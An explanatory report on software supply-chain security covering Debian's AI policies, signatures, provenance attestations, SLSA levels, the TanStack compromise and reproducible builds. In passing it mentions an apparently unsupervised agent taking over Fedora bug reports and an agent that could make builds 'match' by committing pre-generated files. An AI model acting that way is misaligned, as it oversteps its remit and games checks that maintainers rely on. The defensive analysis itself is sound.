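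The proposals to reject AI in Debian made allowances for upstream projects. "Reject LLMs as far as practical" called a complete ban "currently impractical" because many upstream projects take a different view. The proposal to put a ban in the Social Contract exempted upstream projects and their patches and security fixes, although its wording seems to leave room for including upstream projects later.

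Aigars Mahinovs, a Debian contributor, called this inconsistent while the vote was under way. In *Optimistic take on AI*, Mahinovs (2026) argued that if the copyright status of AI output is really too unclear for Debian, Debian should ban all software that contains such output, continue the kernel from a version that predates AI, and reject fixes for flaws that AI found. Otherwise, the same person could write a program with AI outside Debian one day and package it for Debian the next.

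The strength of this objection depends on the reason for the ban. The copyright argument can't justify the exemption, because under the ban's own rationale Debian requires clear licensing for everything it includes, and unclear rights in the kernel would affect far more users than unclear rights in a packaging script. The quality argument has a similar problem, since bad AI-written code can do at least as much harm in the kernel as in Debian's build instructions. A distribution could reply that it is responsible above all for its own work, but its users also depend on the software it packages.

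The argument about contributors' time is stronger. "Debian is created by humans" rests mainly on the concern that people who submit AI output leave other volunteers to do the extra checking. When upstream's maintainers accept an agent's patch, they do most of that checking, and Debian's packager receives a finished release as before. Another reason given for the ban is that newcomers who rely on AI don't learn packaging and can't later replace experienced members. A rule limited to Debian's own contributions can address both concerns without refusing any upstream code.

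The exemption makes sense as protection for volunteers. But a distribution's ban would do very little for a company that chose the distribution to avoid AI-written code in its products.

### Enforcement

Even within their narrow scope, the rules depend mostly on contributors following them voluntarily, because reviewers can't tell from a patch whether AI wrote it. One of Debian's proposals acknowledged that AI use "can be hard if not impossible to detect", and the text of the proposed ban called it a statement of intent that members would follow in good faith.

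Distributions can rely more on good faith than projects on GitHub can, because their members know one another and have reputations to lose. A packager who has worked on Debian for ten years is unlikely to break a rule after voting on it. Strangers have less reason to follow the rules, and Fedora's policy was already in force when an apparently unsupervised agent took over bug reports there in May 2026.

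Some projects specify what happens if someone breaks the rules. Chimera bars contributors found using AI from contributing again, and Fedora takes complaints through private tickets to its council. The Debian proposal to reject AI as far as practical would have treated violations as misconduct, with "swift and proportionate disciplinary action". Penalties may deter careless contributors, but someone first has to establish that a rule was broken, and a person who writes clumsy code by hand could be falsely accused. NetBSD avoids some of this difficulty by requiring approval in advance, which gives developers a way to use AI openly.

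Disclosure rules can also penalize honest contributors. If reviewers treat a tagged patch with more suspicion or refuse it outright, a contributor gains by leaving the tag out. Mahinovs makes this point about the "cautious approach", which invited people to disclose AI use but also confirmed that maintainers could reject AI-assisted work. Some kernel contributors who left out the tag may have done so for this reason. If so, the tagged patches come from the more conscientious contributors, and a distributor who checked only those would miss the AI-assisted patches from less conscientious ones.

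A tag can still be useful in a particular case. In October, Torvalds posted ten patches to speed up access to files that many processors read at once. Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code had written the implementation and tests under his direction, and Torvalds ran the speed measurements himself. According to Slashdot, reviewers then found a race condition, a fault that depends on the order in which operations run. The reviewers knew AI had written the code and had a named developer to question about it.

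Even when upstream's tags are complete, the source archives that packagers download normally leave out the commit messages containing the tags. To find out which changes in a release came from AI, a packager would have to search the history of upstream's repository, and none of the distributions' rules compared here requires that.

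## What do a signature and a provenance record prove?

If a release came with a trustworthy account of its origin, packagers wouldn't have to search upstream's history. npm, PyPI and other registries now distribute signed records of this kind. These records now show quite reliably which project and build service produced a file, but they contain almost nothing about who wrote or read the code.

### Keys that last for years

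The oldest kind of signature uses a private key that its owner keeps for years. *A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) compared five registries and found that Maven Central, the main one for Java, still requires this kind of signature on every file. Kalu and Davis explain that Debian signs an index of its archive, and users' machines check that signature when they install packages.

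A user has to know whose key made such a signature before relying on it. Debian has few keys and can ship them with the operating system, but a Python developer would have needed a reliable copy of every maintainer's key. PyPI dropped signatures in PGP, the usual format, before it introduced a newer kind (PyPI, 2024).

A thief can also use a stolen signing key until the owner notices and persuades everyone to stop trusting it. The xz attack required no theft, because Jia Tan was entitled to publish the project's releases.

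### Keys that last for minutes

Sigstore, a free public signing service, avoids most of these problems by using each key once:

1. The signer's computer creates a new key pair.
2. The signer logs in with an identity they already have, such as an email account. An automated job can use the identity its build service gives it.
3. Sigstore checks the login and issues a certificate that ties the public key to that identity for a few minutes.
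4. The signer signs the file's hash, and Sigstore enters the signature in a public log.
5. The computer deletes the private key.

Years later, a user can check from the log that the signature was made during the minutes when the certificate was valid. Maintainers can also watch the log for signatures in their name that they never made. Attackers have no old key to steal, but someone who takes over the identity can get a new certificate in its name.

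Trusted publishing uses the same kind of identity for uploads. A maintainer tells the registry which repository and workflow may publish the package. A workflow is a file of instructions for a build service such as GitHub Actions. When the workflow runs, the build service gives it a short-lived token that names the repository and workflow, and the registry accepts the upload if both match what the maintainer registered. Trusted publishing became generally available on npm in July 2025 (GitHub, 2025). A package can now have several such registrations, and npm accepts an upload that matches any of them, according to GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm*.

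A project that publishes this way no longer needs a permanent token like the one stolen from LiteLLM, but it still has to revoke its old tokens. In 2024, attackers published two malicious releases of Ultralytics, a Python package for image recognition, through the project's own workflow. They then uploaded two more with a token that nobody had revoked, according to Santos-Grueiro.

The registry can't publish the workflow's token as evidence of where a file came from. Trail of Bits' *Attestations* (2024) describes how the workflow can instead use the same identity to sign a public record through Sigstore. On npm, trusted publishing creates this record, called a provenance attestation, automatically. Martin-Jones says in *Introducing PyPI digital attestation support* that these records helped responders audit the Ultralytics attack.

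### What a provenance attestation contains

The sample below is roughly what npm would publish for version 2.4.1 of the leap-year library if it were a JavaScript package. The names and hashes are invented, and the layout is simplified.

```
subject
  name                  leapdates-2.4.1.tgz
  sha512                5d41c0...9ae7
predicateType           SLSA provenance, version 1
predicate
  buildDefinition
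    workflow repository   leapdates/leapdates
    workflow file         release.yml
    workflow ref          refs/tags/v2.4.1
    source commit         7c3e91...04bd
  runDetails
    builder               GitHub-hosted runner
    invocation            run 18204, attempt 1
```

A provenance record's subject is the file it describes, and its predicate holds the claims about that file. The "ref" is the branch or tag the workflow ran from. On PyPI, the usual attestation records the upload, and the repository and workflow appear in the signer's certificate.

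A consumer, such as an integrator's installation program, can apply a policy to this record before it accepts the file. A reasonable policy would require all of the following:

- the hash in the record matches the downloaded file;
- the signature is valid and appears in Sigstore's log;
- the builder is one that the consumer trusts;
- the repository and workflow are the expected ones for this package;
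- the ref is a release tag or a release branch.

Attackers can build malware in their own repository and get a valid attestation for it, so the consumer also has to know which repository to expect. Many tools learn this from earlier releases, but then a detail that changes with each release can set off false alarms. Santos-Grueiro tested a policy that raised an alert whenever any part of the signer's identity changed. It flagged 125 of 165 packages, largely because the identity includes the branch or tag. Ignoring the branch or tag reduced the number to 23.

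### How many packages have one

Published adoption figures range from 2% to more than half, mainly because they count different things.

| What was counted | Share with an attestation | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Popular npm packages that release regularly | 51.4% | Santos-Grueiro |
| Randomly drawn npm packages that release regularly | 25.9% | Santos-Grueiro |
| Sampled PyPI packages that release regularly | 40% | Santos-Grueiro |
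| All uploads to PyPI in 2025 | 17% | PyPI |
| Latest releases of packages in four registries, including npm and PyPI | 2.0% to 6.6%, depending on the registry | Solarin and colleagues |

*Reproducibility is Not Enough* (Solarin, Kalu and colleagues, 2026) reports the lowest figures and counts packages whether or not anyone still maintains them. Santos-Grueiro included only packages with at least four releases between April 2024 and September 2026, and some of those samples favoured packages that publish very often. The 51.4% figure is the most relevant to widely used npm components.

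Trusted publishing is growing. PyPI reported that more than 50,000 projects used it by the end of 2025 and that it accounted for over 20% of the year's uploads. Its share of monthly uploads had passed 25% by October, according to PyPI (2025).

At these rates, an integrator that refused every npm package without provenance would lose about half of even the popular ones. pnpm, a program that installs npm packages, therefore offers a less strict rule. Since November 2025, users have been able to set it to refuse any release with weaker evidence than an earlier release of the same package. Santos-Grueiro found 4,516 public GitHub repositories that had turned this setting on.

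In Santos-Grueiro's test, the rule blocked the latest version of 16 of the 1,000 most-downloaded packages. Fourteen of those blocks came from one release of semver, a component for comparing version numbers. The release was a genuine security fix that a maintainer had published by hand for users of an older version.

The rule did less well against attacks. Santos-Grueiro reconstructed 12 incidents in which attackers published with stolen credentials. The rule flagged 17 of the 41 malicious releases, all of them in the five incidents where the package already had attestations. It would have missed the attack on LiteLLM, which adopted attestations only afterward. The rule checks what kind of evidence a release has, not whose it is, so the attackers could have used the access they had to add evidence and get 15 of the 17 flagged releases past it.

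### The SLSA build levels

A provenance record is only as reliable as the system that produces it. SLSA grades build systems on a scale from 0, which has no requirements, to 3.

| Build level | Requirement | Main protection | Whom the consumer trusts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A record of how the package was built | Against mistakes | Whoever supplied the record |
| 2 | A hosted build service produces and signs the record | Against tampering after the build | Each developer who can influence the build |
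| 3 | The service also isolates builds from one another and from the signing key | Against tampering during the build | The build service |

Even at Level 2, an impostor who uploads a package under a similar name can't produce provenance from the real project's repository. Level 2 would also have made the xz attack harder. If a hosted service had built the release archive from the repository, Jia Tan would have had to put the altered script in the repository or the workflow, where other people could have seen it.

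### The TanStack compromise

TanStack is a family of JavaScript libraries for building web applications. On 11 May 2026, between about 19:20 and 19:26 UTC, attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages, two of each. GitLab's security advisory *CVE-2026-45321* (2026) records that the uploads came through the project's own trusted publisher and that nobody had modified the release workflow. The malware stole credentials and spread to more than 170 packages in all. Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software, was among the companies hit through TanStack's packages.

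According to SLSA's maintainers, an automated job ran code from an outsider's pull request with the project's own privileges. That code left altered files in a cache of reusable files that the release workflow also used. When the workflow next ran, it loaded the altered files, and the malicious code in them took over the workflow's identity and published the packages.

The attestations on these packages were valid and accurate. They named the right repository, workflow and builder, so a policy like the one above would have accepted all 84 versions. The evidence of the attack was outside the attestations, because both release runs had failed at a test step, yet new packages had appeared on npm. An alert for packages published by failed runs could have exposed the attack within minutes, according to SLSA's maintainers, but the standard verification tools don't check for this.

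#### Level 2 or Level 3

VentureBeat reported that every malicious version carried a valid SLSA Build Level 3 attestation. SLSA's maintainers replied that the signatures were valid but that npm's built-in provenance reaches only Level 2. A valid signature doesn't prove the level, because the level depends on how the build service works. The provenance record names the build service, but a consumer still has to know what that service guarantees.

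At Level 3, the service must prevent a build from planting false entries in a cache that another build uses, accessing the service's signing secrets, or influencing the environment of the next build. The TanStack attack broke all three rules. SLSA's maintainers therefore argue that a Level 3 service would have blocked this route. They have an interest in defending their standard, but its requirements clearly support their argument here.

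Level 3 would not stop every attack that goes through a project's own pipeline. If a maintainer merges malicious code, a Level 3 service will build it and sign an accurate record of the build. On GitHub, developers currently reach Level 3 by using a shared workflow instead of writing their own, so consumers also have to trust whoever controls that workflow.

An integrator that required Level 3 would have been safe from the malicious TanStack packages, but it would also have had to refuse TanStack's genuine releases and every other npm package that has only the built-in provenance. Installing from an independent rebuilder, which builds the same source on its own machines, would also have avoided the poisoned cache.

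Attacks of this kind are still a small part of the total. In a census of npm malware advisories from April 2023 to September 2026, Santos-Grueiro counted 4,229 malicious versions of established packages, of which 119 came through a project's own trusted publisher. Most of those 119 are probably TanStack's 84. The number could grow as more projects give up permanent tokens, because attackers will then have to go through the workflow.

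### When an agent wrote the code

TanStack's attestations accurately described a compromised build, and an attestation can also accurately describe a sound build of code that nobody understood. Suppose an agent writes the leap-year fix, a maintainer merges it without opening the diff, and the release workflow builds version 2.4.1. The attestation has the same fields, with the same repository, workflow and builder, as it would if the maintainer had written the fix by hand and two colleagues had reviewed it. If the agent is also allowed to start the release workflow, the package can reach npm without a person doing anything after the first prompt.

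A consumer can follow the source commit in the record back to the repository and look for a review there, but sometimes the record names the wrong commit. Solarin and colleagues found projects whose release workflow changes the source, for example to update the version number, and then publishes the result. The record then names the commit that started the workflow, not the one that went into the package.

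### Recording review at the merge

SLSA's Source Track addresses part of this problem by having the code host sign a record when a change enters a protected branch. SLSA's *Source* defines four levels, each building on the one before. Level 1 requires version control. Level 2 adds a permanent history and signed records of who changed what and when. At Level 3, the host enforces the project's own rules, such as passing certain tests before a merge. Level 4 requires two trusted people to agree to every change.

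SLSA defines a trusted person as a human whom the organisation has authorised to propose and approve changes, so an agent's approval doesn't count towards the two trusted persons required. If an agent proposes the leap-year fix from its own account, two people have to review it, but if a developer submits the same code from a personal account, the developer counts as one of the two and only one other person has to review it. A project that follows the rule exactly therefore checks agent-written code less when its developers don't disclose that an agent wrote it.

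An organisation may also allow a "trusted robot" to merge changes without the usual review. SLSA's examples are Dependabot and programs that move code between repositories. A trusted robot must work in explicitly defined contexts, and no single person may be able to influence its identity or code. Dependabot does a narrow, predictable job, but a coding agent's behaviour depends on its instructions and on whatever it reads, including bug reports by strangers. The definition doesn't mention these inputs. An organisation could argue that its agent qualifies, and a consumer who saw only "Level 4" wouldn't know that it had done so.

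SLSA Level 4 would still be a large improvement for the many projects that accept changes without a recorded human review. It also requires the review to cover the final version of a change, so an author can't get approval and then change the code. But SLSA only recommends that reviews cover the code's security-relevant properties, so a quick "lgtm" from the second person satisfies the rule.

### Summary attestations

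Few integrators could check the source and build records of every transitive dependency. SLSA lets them rely on someone else's check through a verification summary attestation. A verifier, such as a registry, a distribution or a company's security team, tests an artifact and its records against a policy and signs the result. In an example from SLSA's specification, a file passes at Build Level 3, and 5 of its 13 dependencies were verified at Level 3, 7 at Level 2 and 1 at Level 1.

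The summary names the verifier and the policy, and consumers are supposed to accept it only from a signer authorized to sign for that verifier. They don't need to see the underlying records, so a producer can keep some details confidential, such as the fact that a release fixes a flaw that isn't public yet. Macaron, a tool described in Oracle's *Verification Summary Attestations*, already issues these summaries.

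This format would suit a distributor that wanted to vouch for critical components. The code host's own summaries can also include properties that a project defines. For example, a project could define a property to mean that a person had read all agent-written code in a release. But SLSA leaves the meaning of such properties to the organisation, and the host can only confirm that it enforced some control, such as requiring a reviewer to tick a box.

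### Signed records of AI authorship

None of these records has a standard field for whether AI wrote the code, and labels in commits can miss most of an agent's work. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026) describes a project in which language models wrote all the code of a computer-checked proof, but reports that only 788 of the project's 2,778 commits (28.4%) were marked as an agent's work. Early in the project, agents running on developers' computers used the Git identity already set up there, so the missing labels were not an attempt to hide anything.

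A label doesn't prove authorship either, because anyone can type one. *Agents on the Patch Path* (2026), a study of security fixes on GitHub, therefore treats all such labels as unverified declarations of authorship.

The most detailed proposal for something stronger comes from JFrog, a company that sells software for storing and distributing packages. *Agentic process evidence* (Kainan and Hershman, 2026) proposes recording each session in which an agent worked on a change, including the prompts, the tools it used and its replies. When someone commits the code, a separate program signs a statement that ties the commit to the hashes of those session logs. The statement must name an accountable owner and the harness, which is the program that runs the model and gives it tools. It may also name the model and the human reviewers.

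Like the kernel's tags, these records could help a distributor find the commits that a faulty model had worked on, if they included the model's name. Nobody could edit a log afterwards without changing its hash. But as Kainan and Hershman acknowledge, a valid signature doesn't show that the signed claims are true or that no relevant fact is missing. Their paper describes a design but reports no results from using it.

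The proposal also records that a review took place, but not how good it was. In the paper's main example, three agent sessions produce a change in just under 20 minutes, and the named reviewer also owns the change. A policy that required only human review would accept the change, even though nobody independent had looked at it. *Bridging the Gap on AI-Assisted Scientific Software Development Through Transparency and Traceability* (2026) applies a stricter principle to scientific software, treating the person who directs the agent as the author, so someone else has to verify the work. It also warns that AI-written summaries of session logs left out or obscured some of the agent's decisions, so a reviewer who needs to know why an agent did something may have to read the full log.

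Kainan and Hershman describe two other proposals, both drafts from 2026. Agent Trace records which lines of a repository an agent wrote. TRACE ties a model's identity to a measurement of the environment in which it ran and to a hash of its tool use, but not to the resulting commit. *EVM-Anchored Provenance for AI-Assisted Code Evolution* (2026) proposes storing a history of AI-assisted changes on a blockchain, which makes the history hard to alter later but doesn't by itself stop someone from recording an invented one.

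An agent could also have its own verified identity, so that its work didn't appear under a developer's name. This would help a project hold the right operator responsible. But *AI Identity* (2026), a survey of agent identity standards, points out that the standards don't address whether an agent continues to act consistently with the identity and permissions it was given.

All of these schemes depend on who controls the recording. A company can run its agents on its own servers, deny them access to the signing key and reject any commit without a record. An open-source project receives changes from strangers' computers, where the contributor controls both the agent and the program that records it. An AI company could sign records of the sessions on its own servers, but a contributor could still copy the code by hand into a new commit without the record, and the project would receive an ordinary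 commit under a person's name. A project that rejected every commit without a record of AI use would also reject code that people had written themselves.

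## What does a reproducible build prove?

TanStack's attestations were accurate but contained no sign that malware had taken over the build. Anyone who built the same source on an unaffected machine would have got a package without the malware and could have seen that it differed from the one on npm.

This comparison is easiest when a build is reproducible, meaning that the same source built in the same specified environment always gives a bit-for-bit identical artifact. If an independent rebuilder gets the published hash, an attacker who tampered with the original build must have tampered with the rebuilder's in exactly the same way. Users then don't have to rely only on the original build machine or whoever signed its records.

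### Why two builds of the same source differ

A developer who builds the leap-year library from the same files on Monday and again on Tuesday will often get two different hashes. A single changed byte in the output changes the hash, and the output can include many details about the machine and the time of the build.

| What varies | How it changes the artifact | Usual remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Date and time | A tool writes the build date into a manual page or an archive | Give all tools one fixed date, through a setting called SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH |
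| File order | Disks list a folder's files in different orders, and the build packs them in that order | Sort the list first |
| Build path | Debugging information includes a folder name such as /home/anna/leapdates | Tell the compiler to leave the path out |
| Language settings | Sorting rules differ between languages | Use the same plain setting everywhere |
| Processor cores | The build divides its work differently on a larger machine | Fix the number of parallel jobs |
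| Random numbers | A tool writes out its data in random order | Sort the output or fix the random seed |
| Tool versions | A newer compiler produces different machine code | Record the exact versions and install them again |
| Downloads | The build fetches whatever is online that day | Include the files in the source |

Members of the Debian community started the Reproducible Builds project in 2015 to remove such causes, according to *Lila* (Malka and Engelen, 2026). Some causes are hard to guess. In its news for May 2026, Reproducible Builds (2026) describes a Debian package, condor, that included the build machine's kernel version. A user also found that the search tool grep was reproducible on the rebuilder of Arch Linux, another distribution, but not on the user's own rebuilder, because the build had downloaded translations from the internet.

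Developers sometimes add randomness on purpose. Some Rust programs include random bytes chosen during the build as a secret that makes one kind of attack harder. A project member pointed out that distributions give every user the same compiled program, so the secret is public (Reproducible Builds' report for April 2026).

Many packages that use the same tool can fail to build reproducibly for the same reason, so one repair can fix them all. In *Does Functional Package Management Enable Reproducible Builds at Scale?*, Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann (2025) found that a single change had made 3,052 packages reproducible in Nix, a package system that describes every input to a build.

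### How a rebuilder checks a package

Suppose Debian's build machine has just built version 2.4.1 of the leap-year library.

1. The build machine saves a .buildinfo file with the exact versions of the tools it used and the hash of the finished package.
2. A rebuilder downloads the same source, installs the same versions and builds the package on its own machine.
3. The rebuilder compares the hash of its package with the hash of the one Debian distributes.
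4. If they differ, a program called diffoscope unpacks both packages and shows where the contents differ.

A person then has to decide whether the difference is harmless, such as a date in a manual page, or a sign of tampering. The comparison doesn't always provide enough information to decide. Paul Gevers, a member of Debian's release team, acknowledged that when packages differ only in the identifier that the compiler gives each program, the log omits the underlying difference. That difference probably appears only in separate debugging packages, which Debian doesn't yet compare automatically.

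Debian has two services that test whether builds are reproducible, and only the newer one can expose a compromised build machine. The older service builds each package twice under deliberately different conditions and compares the results. This is a good stress test, but it doesn't check the packages that users download. The newer service, reproduce.debian.net, rebuilds the packages Debian distributes, using their .buildinfo files, as BornHack's *reproduce.debian.net* explains.

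Doing the check soon after the release helps. Nanni, Malka and colleagues tried to rebuild 18,904 Android app versions that the app collection F-Droid had already confirmed as reproducible. According to Reproducible Builds' report for July 2026, 83% still built, and 94% of those were identical to the original. Only about 78% of the versions could still pass the check. Builds failed mainly because a dependency was no longer available.

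### Several rebuilders

With one rebuilder, an attacker has to compromise two build systems instead of one, and each further rebuilder adds another. As an invented example, if an attacker had a 1% chance of controlling each of three rebuilders, and these chances were independent, the chance of controlling all three would be one in a million. Independence is more likely if different organisations run the rebuilders on different kinds of machine. Even a single honest rebuilder can report a mismatch, although a mismatch alone doesn't show which of the two builds is compromised.

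Reproducible Builds' June 2026 report describes repro-threshold, a tool that lets users set a Debian machine to install a package only if a chosen number of rebuilders have signed a statement that they reproduced it. The demonstration uses two rebuilders. Requiring every rebuilder to agree gives the strongest protection, but one broken server can then block a security update.

### A compromised compiler

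Rebuilders can agree on a bad artifact if they all use the same bad tool. Ken Thompson described the classic case in his Turing Award lecture. Compilers are usually compiled with an earlier version of themselves. An attacker who controls that earlier version can make it insert a backdoor whenever it compiles the login program, and copy both behaviors into any new version of the compiler it compiles. The attacker can then delete the malicious code from the compiler's source. Every later compiler will still contain it, and nobody can find it by reading source code.

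A rebuilder that follows a .buildinfo file installs the same compiler as the original build machine, so it reproduces the backdoor too. Muto and Suzaki, whose paper the June report summarises, therefore propose recording what happens during the original build, so that outsiders can verify that build without repeating it.

Diverse double-compiling tests the compiler itself with the help of an unrelated one:

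1. Compile the suspect compiler's source code with the unrelated compiler. The result should behave as the source code dictates, but its machine code will look different because another compiler produced it.
2. Use this new compiler to compile the same source code again.
3. Compare the result with what the suspect compiler produces from its own source code.

If the suspect compiler has not been tampered with and its build is reproducible, the two final files are identical, because both came from compilers that follow the same instructions. Thompson's attack would make them differ. The test misses the attack only if the unrelated compiler contains the same trick, and the attacker can't know which compiler a defender will pick.

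Another approach is to start with something small enough for people to read. Reproducible Builds' February 2026 report describes Huberdeau's pnut, a C compiler that needs only readable source files and a standard command shell to build itself. Many independent shells exist, so an attacker would have to corrupt all of them to be sure of success.

These methods take specialist work, but a distribution needs to apply them only to its few basic compilers, not to every package.

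### Debian's rule of May 2026

On 9 May 2026 Debian began to hold back packages that its rebuilders can't reproduce. The rule blocks new packages that fail the check from moving to testing. It also blocks a new version of a package already in testing if that version fails after an earlier one passed. A package that was already in testing and has never been reproducible can stay. Gevers added that maintainers can ask the release team for an exception if they explain why they can't fix the problem.

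Debian could adopt the rule because few packages fail it. The table uses counts that Sibaud took from Debian's service the following week and reported in *Reproductibilité obligatoire, tests de paquets binaires et nouvelle architecture* (2026). Architecture-independent packages, such as most pure Python libraries, work on any type of processor.

| Packages for | Reproduced | Not reproduced | Share reproduced |
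|---|---|---|---|
| Any processor | 23,371 | 414 | 98.3% |
| Intel and AMD, 64-bit | 17,584 | 453 | 97.5% |
| Intel and AMD, 32-bit | 16,929 | 457 | 97.4% |
| ARM, 64-bit | 17,484 | 398 | 97.8% |
| ARM, 32-bit | 16,823 | 450 | 97.4% |
| POWER, 64-bit | 15,877 | 473 | 97.1% |
| RISC-V, 64-bit | 15,902 | 314 | 98.1% |

For POWER and RISC-V, the service itself showed about 90.7%, apparently because it included packages it hadn't tested yet.

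These rates are high for a distribution but less comfortable for a user who wants to install only reproducible packages, because repro-threshold requires every dependency to pass too. If failures were spread evenly at a rate of 2.5%, all thirty dependencies of a program would pass only 47% of the time. In practice the most basic packages do better. By June 2026, every package in Debian's standard container image for unstable was reproducible. (A container image is a bundle of a program and the system files it needs.)

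The share of reproducible packages varies widely among other collections. Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann found that up to 93% of Nix packages were reproducible in 2024. Two thirds of the apps in IzzyOnDroid, a collection of Android apps, were reproducible by June 2026. SUSE, which sells a version of Linux to companies, made reproducible builds an official goal in 2025, according to Reproducible Builds (2025). Its community distribution, openSUSE, added a way to check for reproducible builds to its build service in April 2026. In *What happened with reproducible builds*, Bernhard M. (2026) expected that the remaining work on openSUSE might be finished before 2030.

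Container images that developers define for themselves are reproducible much less often. Solarin sampled 2,000 GitHub repositories with instructions for building such images. Only 56% produced an image, and 2.7% of those images were reproducible without changes to the build setup. Much of the software that companies run from such images may therefore consist of reproducible Debian packages inside an image that isn't reproducible.

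### PyPI and OSS Rebuild

Debian can apply its rule because it builds every package itself and records how. PyPI receives finished files from maintainers and often has no such record. Cannon (2026) lists the gaps in *What's missing to have reproducible builds on PyPI*. Packages don't record where their source code came from. Wheels, the ready-to-install files, have a place to list the tools that built them, but source archives don't. Cannon suggests that build tools could fill in these details automatically, with no extra work for maintainers. Companies that already rebuild packages could then report their successes to PyPI, which would display them. Cannon wants reproducibility to be a bonus, not a requirement.

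Google's OSS Rebuild project works out a package's likely source and build steps from whatever information the package contains, builds it, and publishes a signed provenance record if the result matches the published package. Suozzo (2025), in *Introducing OSS Rebuild*, announced such records for thousands of packages on PyPI, npm and the Rust registry crates.io, at SLSA Build Level 3 and with no effort from their maintainers. Even a package released from a maintainer's laptop can get a Level 3 record if Google can rebuild it. Google later added support for Ruby packages and Debian, but according to its *OSS Rebuild* page, the project still rebuilds only the most popular packages from each registry listed there.

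Dietrich, White and colleagues (2026), in *No Snake Oil*, tested how well this works on PyPI. They ran OSS Rebuild and Oracle's tool Macaron on 10,449 recent releases of popular pure-Python packages. The percentages below are shares of all 10,449 releases.

| | OSS Rebuild | Macaron |
|---|---|---|
| Built successfully | 5,908 (56.5%) | 7,106 (68.0%) |
| Identical to PyPI's file | 1,131 (10.8%) | 1,092 (10.5%) |
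| Equivalent once harmless differences are removed | 4,374 (41.9%) | 3,588 (34.3%) |

The last row shows how much the results depend on the definition of a match. A wheel records the name and version of the tool that built it. It also lists the hashes of its other files, so a different tool version number changes two files without affecting how the program runs. The researchers wrote rules to ignore such differences, along with differences in comments and line endings, and counted a release only if its Python source also matched the repository. They checked by hand, not by machine proof, that the rules can't hide malicious code.

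Many of the failures look repairable. For 343 releases, OSS Rebuild stopped because it looked for a slightly different spelling of the package's name, such as "Pygments" instead of "pygments". In other cases it couldn't find the right commit or didn't recognize the build tool. It failed for that last reason on version 1.83.13 of LiteLLM, the library that attackers had hijacked earlier in the year.

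The study left out 1,731 releases with compiled parts because neither tool builds them. This is a serious gap because tampering is very hard to see in machine code, whereas people can at least read the files in a pure Python package.

PyPI couldn't adopt Debian's rule at these rates. If it blocked every release that wasn't identical to a rebuild, it would reject about nine in ten popular releases, nearly all of them presumably genuine. Warning about mismatches instead would help little, because engineers who see hundreds of false alarms stop reading them. Even with the looser comparison, more than half of the releases would remain unconfirmed.

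### What a matching build leaves unchecked

Suppose the leap-year fix is missing a length check. An AI agent wrote it, a maintainer merged it without reading it, and ten rebuilders in ten countries now build version 2.4.1. All ten get the same artifact as Debian, including the flaw. The match is evidence about the build, not about whether the change was sound or the maintainer was careful in merging it. A malicious change will also pass once a maintainer has merged it.

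The backdoored release archive of xz was a harder case, because the result of a rebuild depends on the source it starts from. Debian built its packages from the archive, so anyone who rebuilt them from it got the backdoor again. In a 2026 talk, Suozzo said that the compromised package was fully reproducible. Rebuilding from the repository would have produced a clean library, because the repository didn't contain the script that activated the backdoor. The hashes would then have differed, although harmless generated files can also cause a mismatch.

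OSS Rebuild tries to start from the repository. Slashdot's *Google Launches OSS Rebuild* lists code missing from the public repository among the compromises OSS Rebuild can detect. In March 2026, Lucas Nussbaum announced debaudit, a related service for Debian that checks whether a source package faithfully matches its upstream source or its packaging repository (Reproducible Builds' report for March 2026). If debaudit had compared Debian's xz package only with upstream's release archive, it would have found nothing wrong, because Debian's copy was faithful.

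Even finding the commit a package was built from can be difficult. Li, Jiang and colleagues studied 2,984 popular PyPI packages and found that version tags seemed to identify the source commit for 85% of them. For the rest, a reviewer would have had to search more than 10.3 million commits in total. Their tool VCAligner matches file contents instead of relying on tags, and reduced that total to fewer than 65,000, as the July report explains.

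Suozzo's team responded to xz by watching builds as well as repeating them. Its system records which programs run, which files they open and what they download. The xz build read files meant for testing even though the tests were turned off, which earlier versions had never done. The program head, which normally just prints the beginning of a file, wrote a file of a kind that only compilers should produce. Suozzo admitted that such signs are easier to spot in hindsight. The system also records less of what happens inside build steps written in Python or Java, and many harmless builds do odd things.

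### Using AI agents to make packages reproducible

Programs have helped with this work for years. *Automated Localization for Unreproducible Builds* (Ren, Xuan and colleagues, 2018) describes a tool that ranks the files most likely to cause a mismatch. The researchers tested it on 671 Debian packages and used it to fix six more packages in Debian and Guix, another distribution.

An AI agent could then write the repair. The task suits agents because a computer can check success by comparing two hashes. But published experiments have mostly dealt with getting software to build at all. *A Benchmark for Language Models in Real-World System Building* (2026) tested six models on packages that failed to build for a different type of processor. The models fixed simple dependency and configuration problems but struggled with processor-specific faults. These results date from January 2026, so current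 models may well do better. *RELAY* (2026) combines reusable rules with repairs by agents to restore old builds, which could help with losses like those at F-Droid. Google names AI-driven rebuilds as a future use of OSS Rebuild's data.

A matching hash doesn't guarantee a good repair, though. An agent could stop a generated file from varying by storing a finished copy in the source for the build to copy. Every rebuild would then match, but nobody could tell from the build how the file was made. Jia Tan hid the xz backdoor in finished files like this, so a maintainer should ask for the steps that generate such a file before merging the repair.

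## Who must review a release before users can install it?

Ten matching rebuilds of the leap-year library don't show that anyone has read its code. Registries, companies and researchers have come up with several ways to add a check after a release is uploaded and before it is installed. A maintainer can approve each release by hand, users can wait a few days, organisations can share records of what they have read, or someone can maintain a collection that admits only selected releases. Approval and waiting take the least work, mainly because nobody has to read any code.

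### Approval by the maintainer

npm made staged publishing available to all maintainers in May 2026. As GitHub's *Staged publishing and new install-time controls for npm* (2026) explains, a staged release goes into a queue, and users can't install it until a maintainer approves it. The process has four steps:

1. The project's build workflow submits the finished package to the queue. This needs no second factor.
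2. npm scans the package for malware, and the approval button stays disabled until the scan is complete.
3. A maintainer looks at the entry in the queue and can download the package to inspect it.
4. The maintainer approves the release with a second factor, and npm makes it available.

Trusted publishing had allowed a workflow to release packages with nobody present. A project can now restrict its workflow to staging, so an attacker who hijacks the workflow can only add malware to the queue. That restriction would probably have stopped the TanStack attack of May 2026. Three weeks later, attackers took over a GitHub account and added commits that belonged to no branch. They then had Red Hat's own pipeline build and publish malicious versions of 32 packages. Those packages also had valid provenance, according to Commit's *OIDC Provenance Didn't Save TanStack or Red Hat*. Commit, which sells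 risk scores for dependencies, argues that staging would have delayed both attacks.

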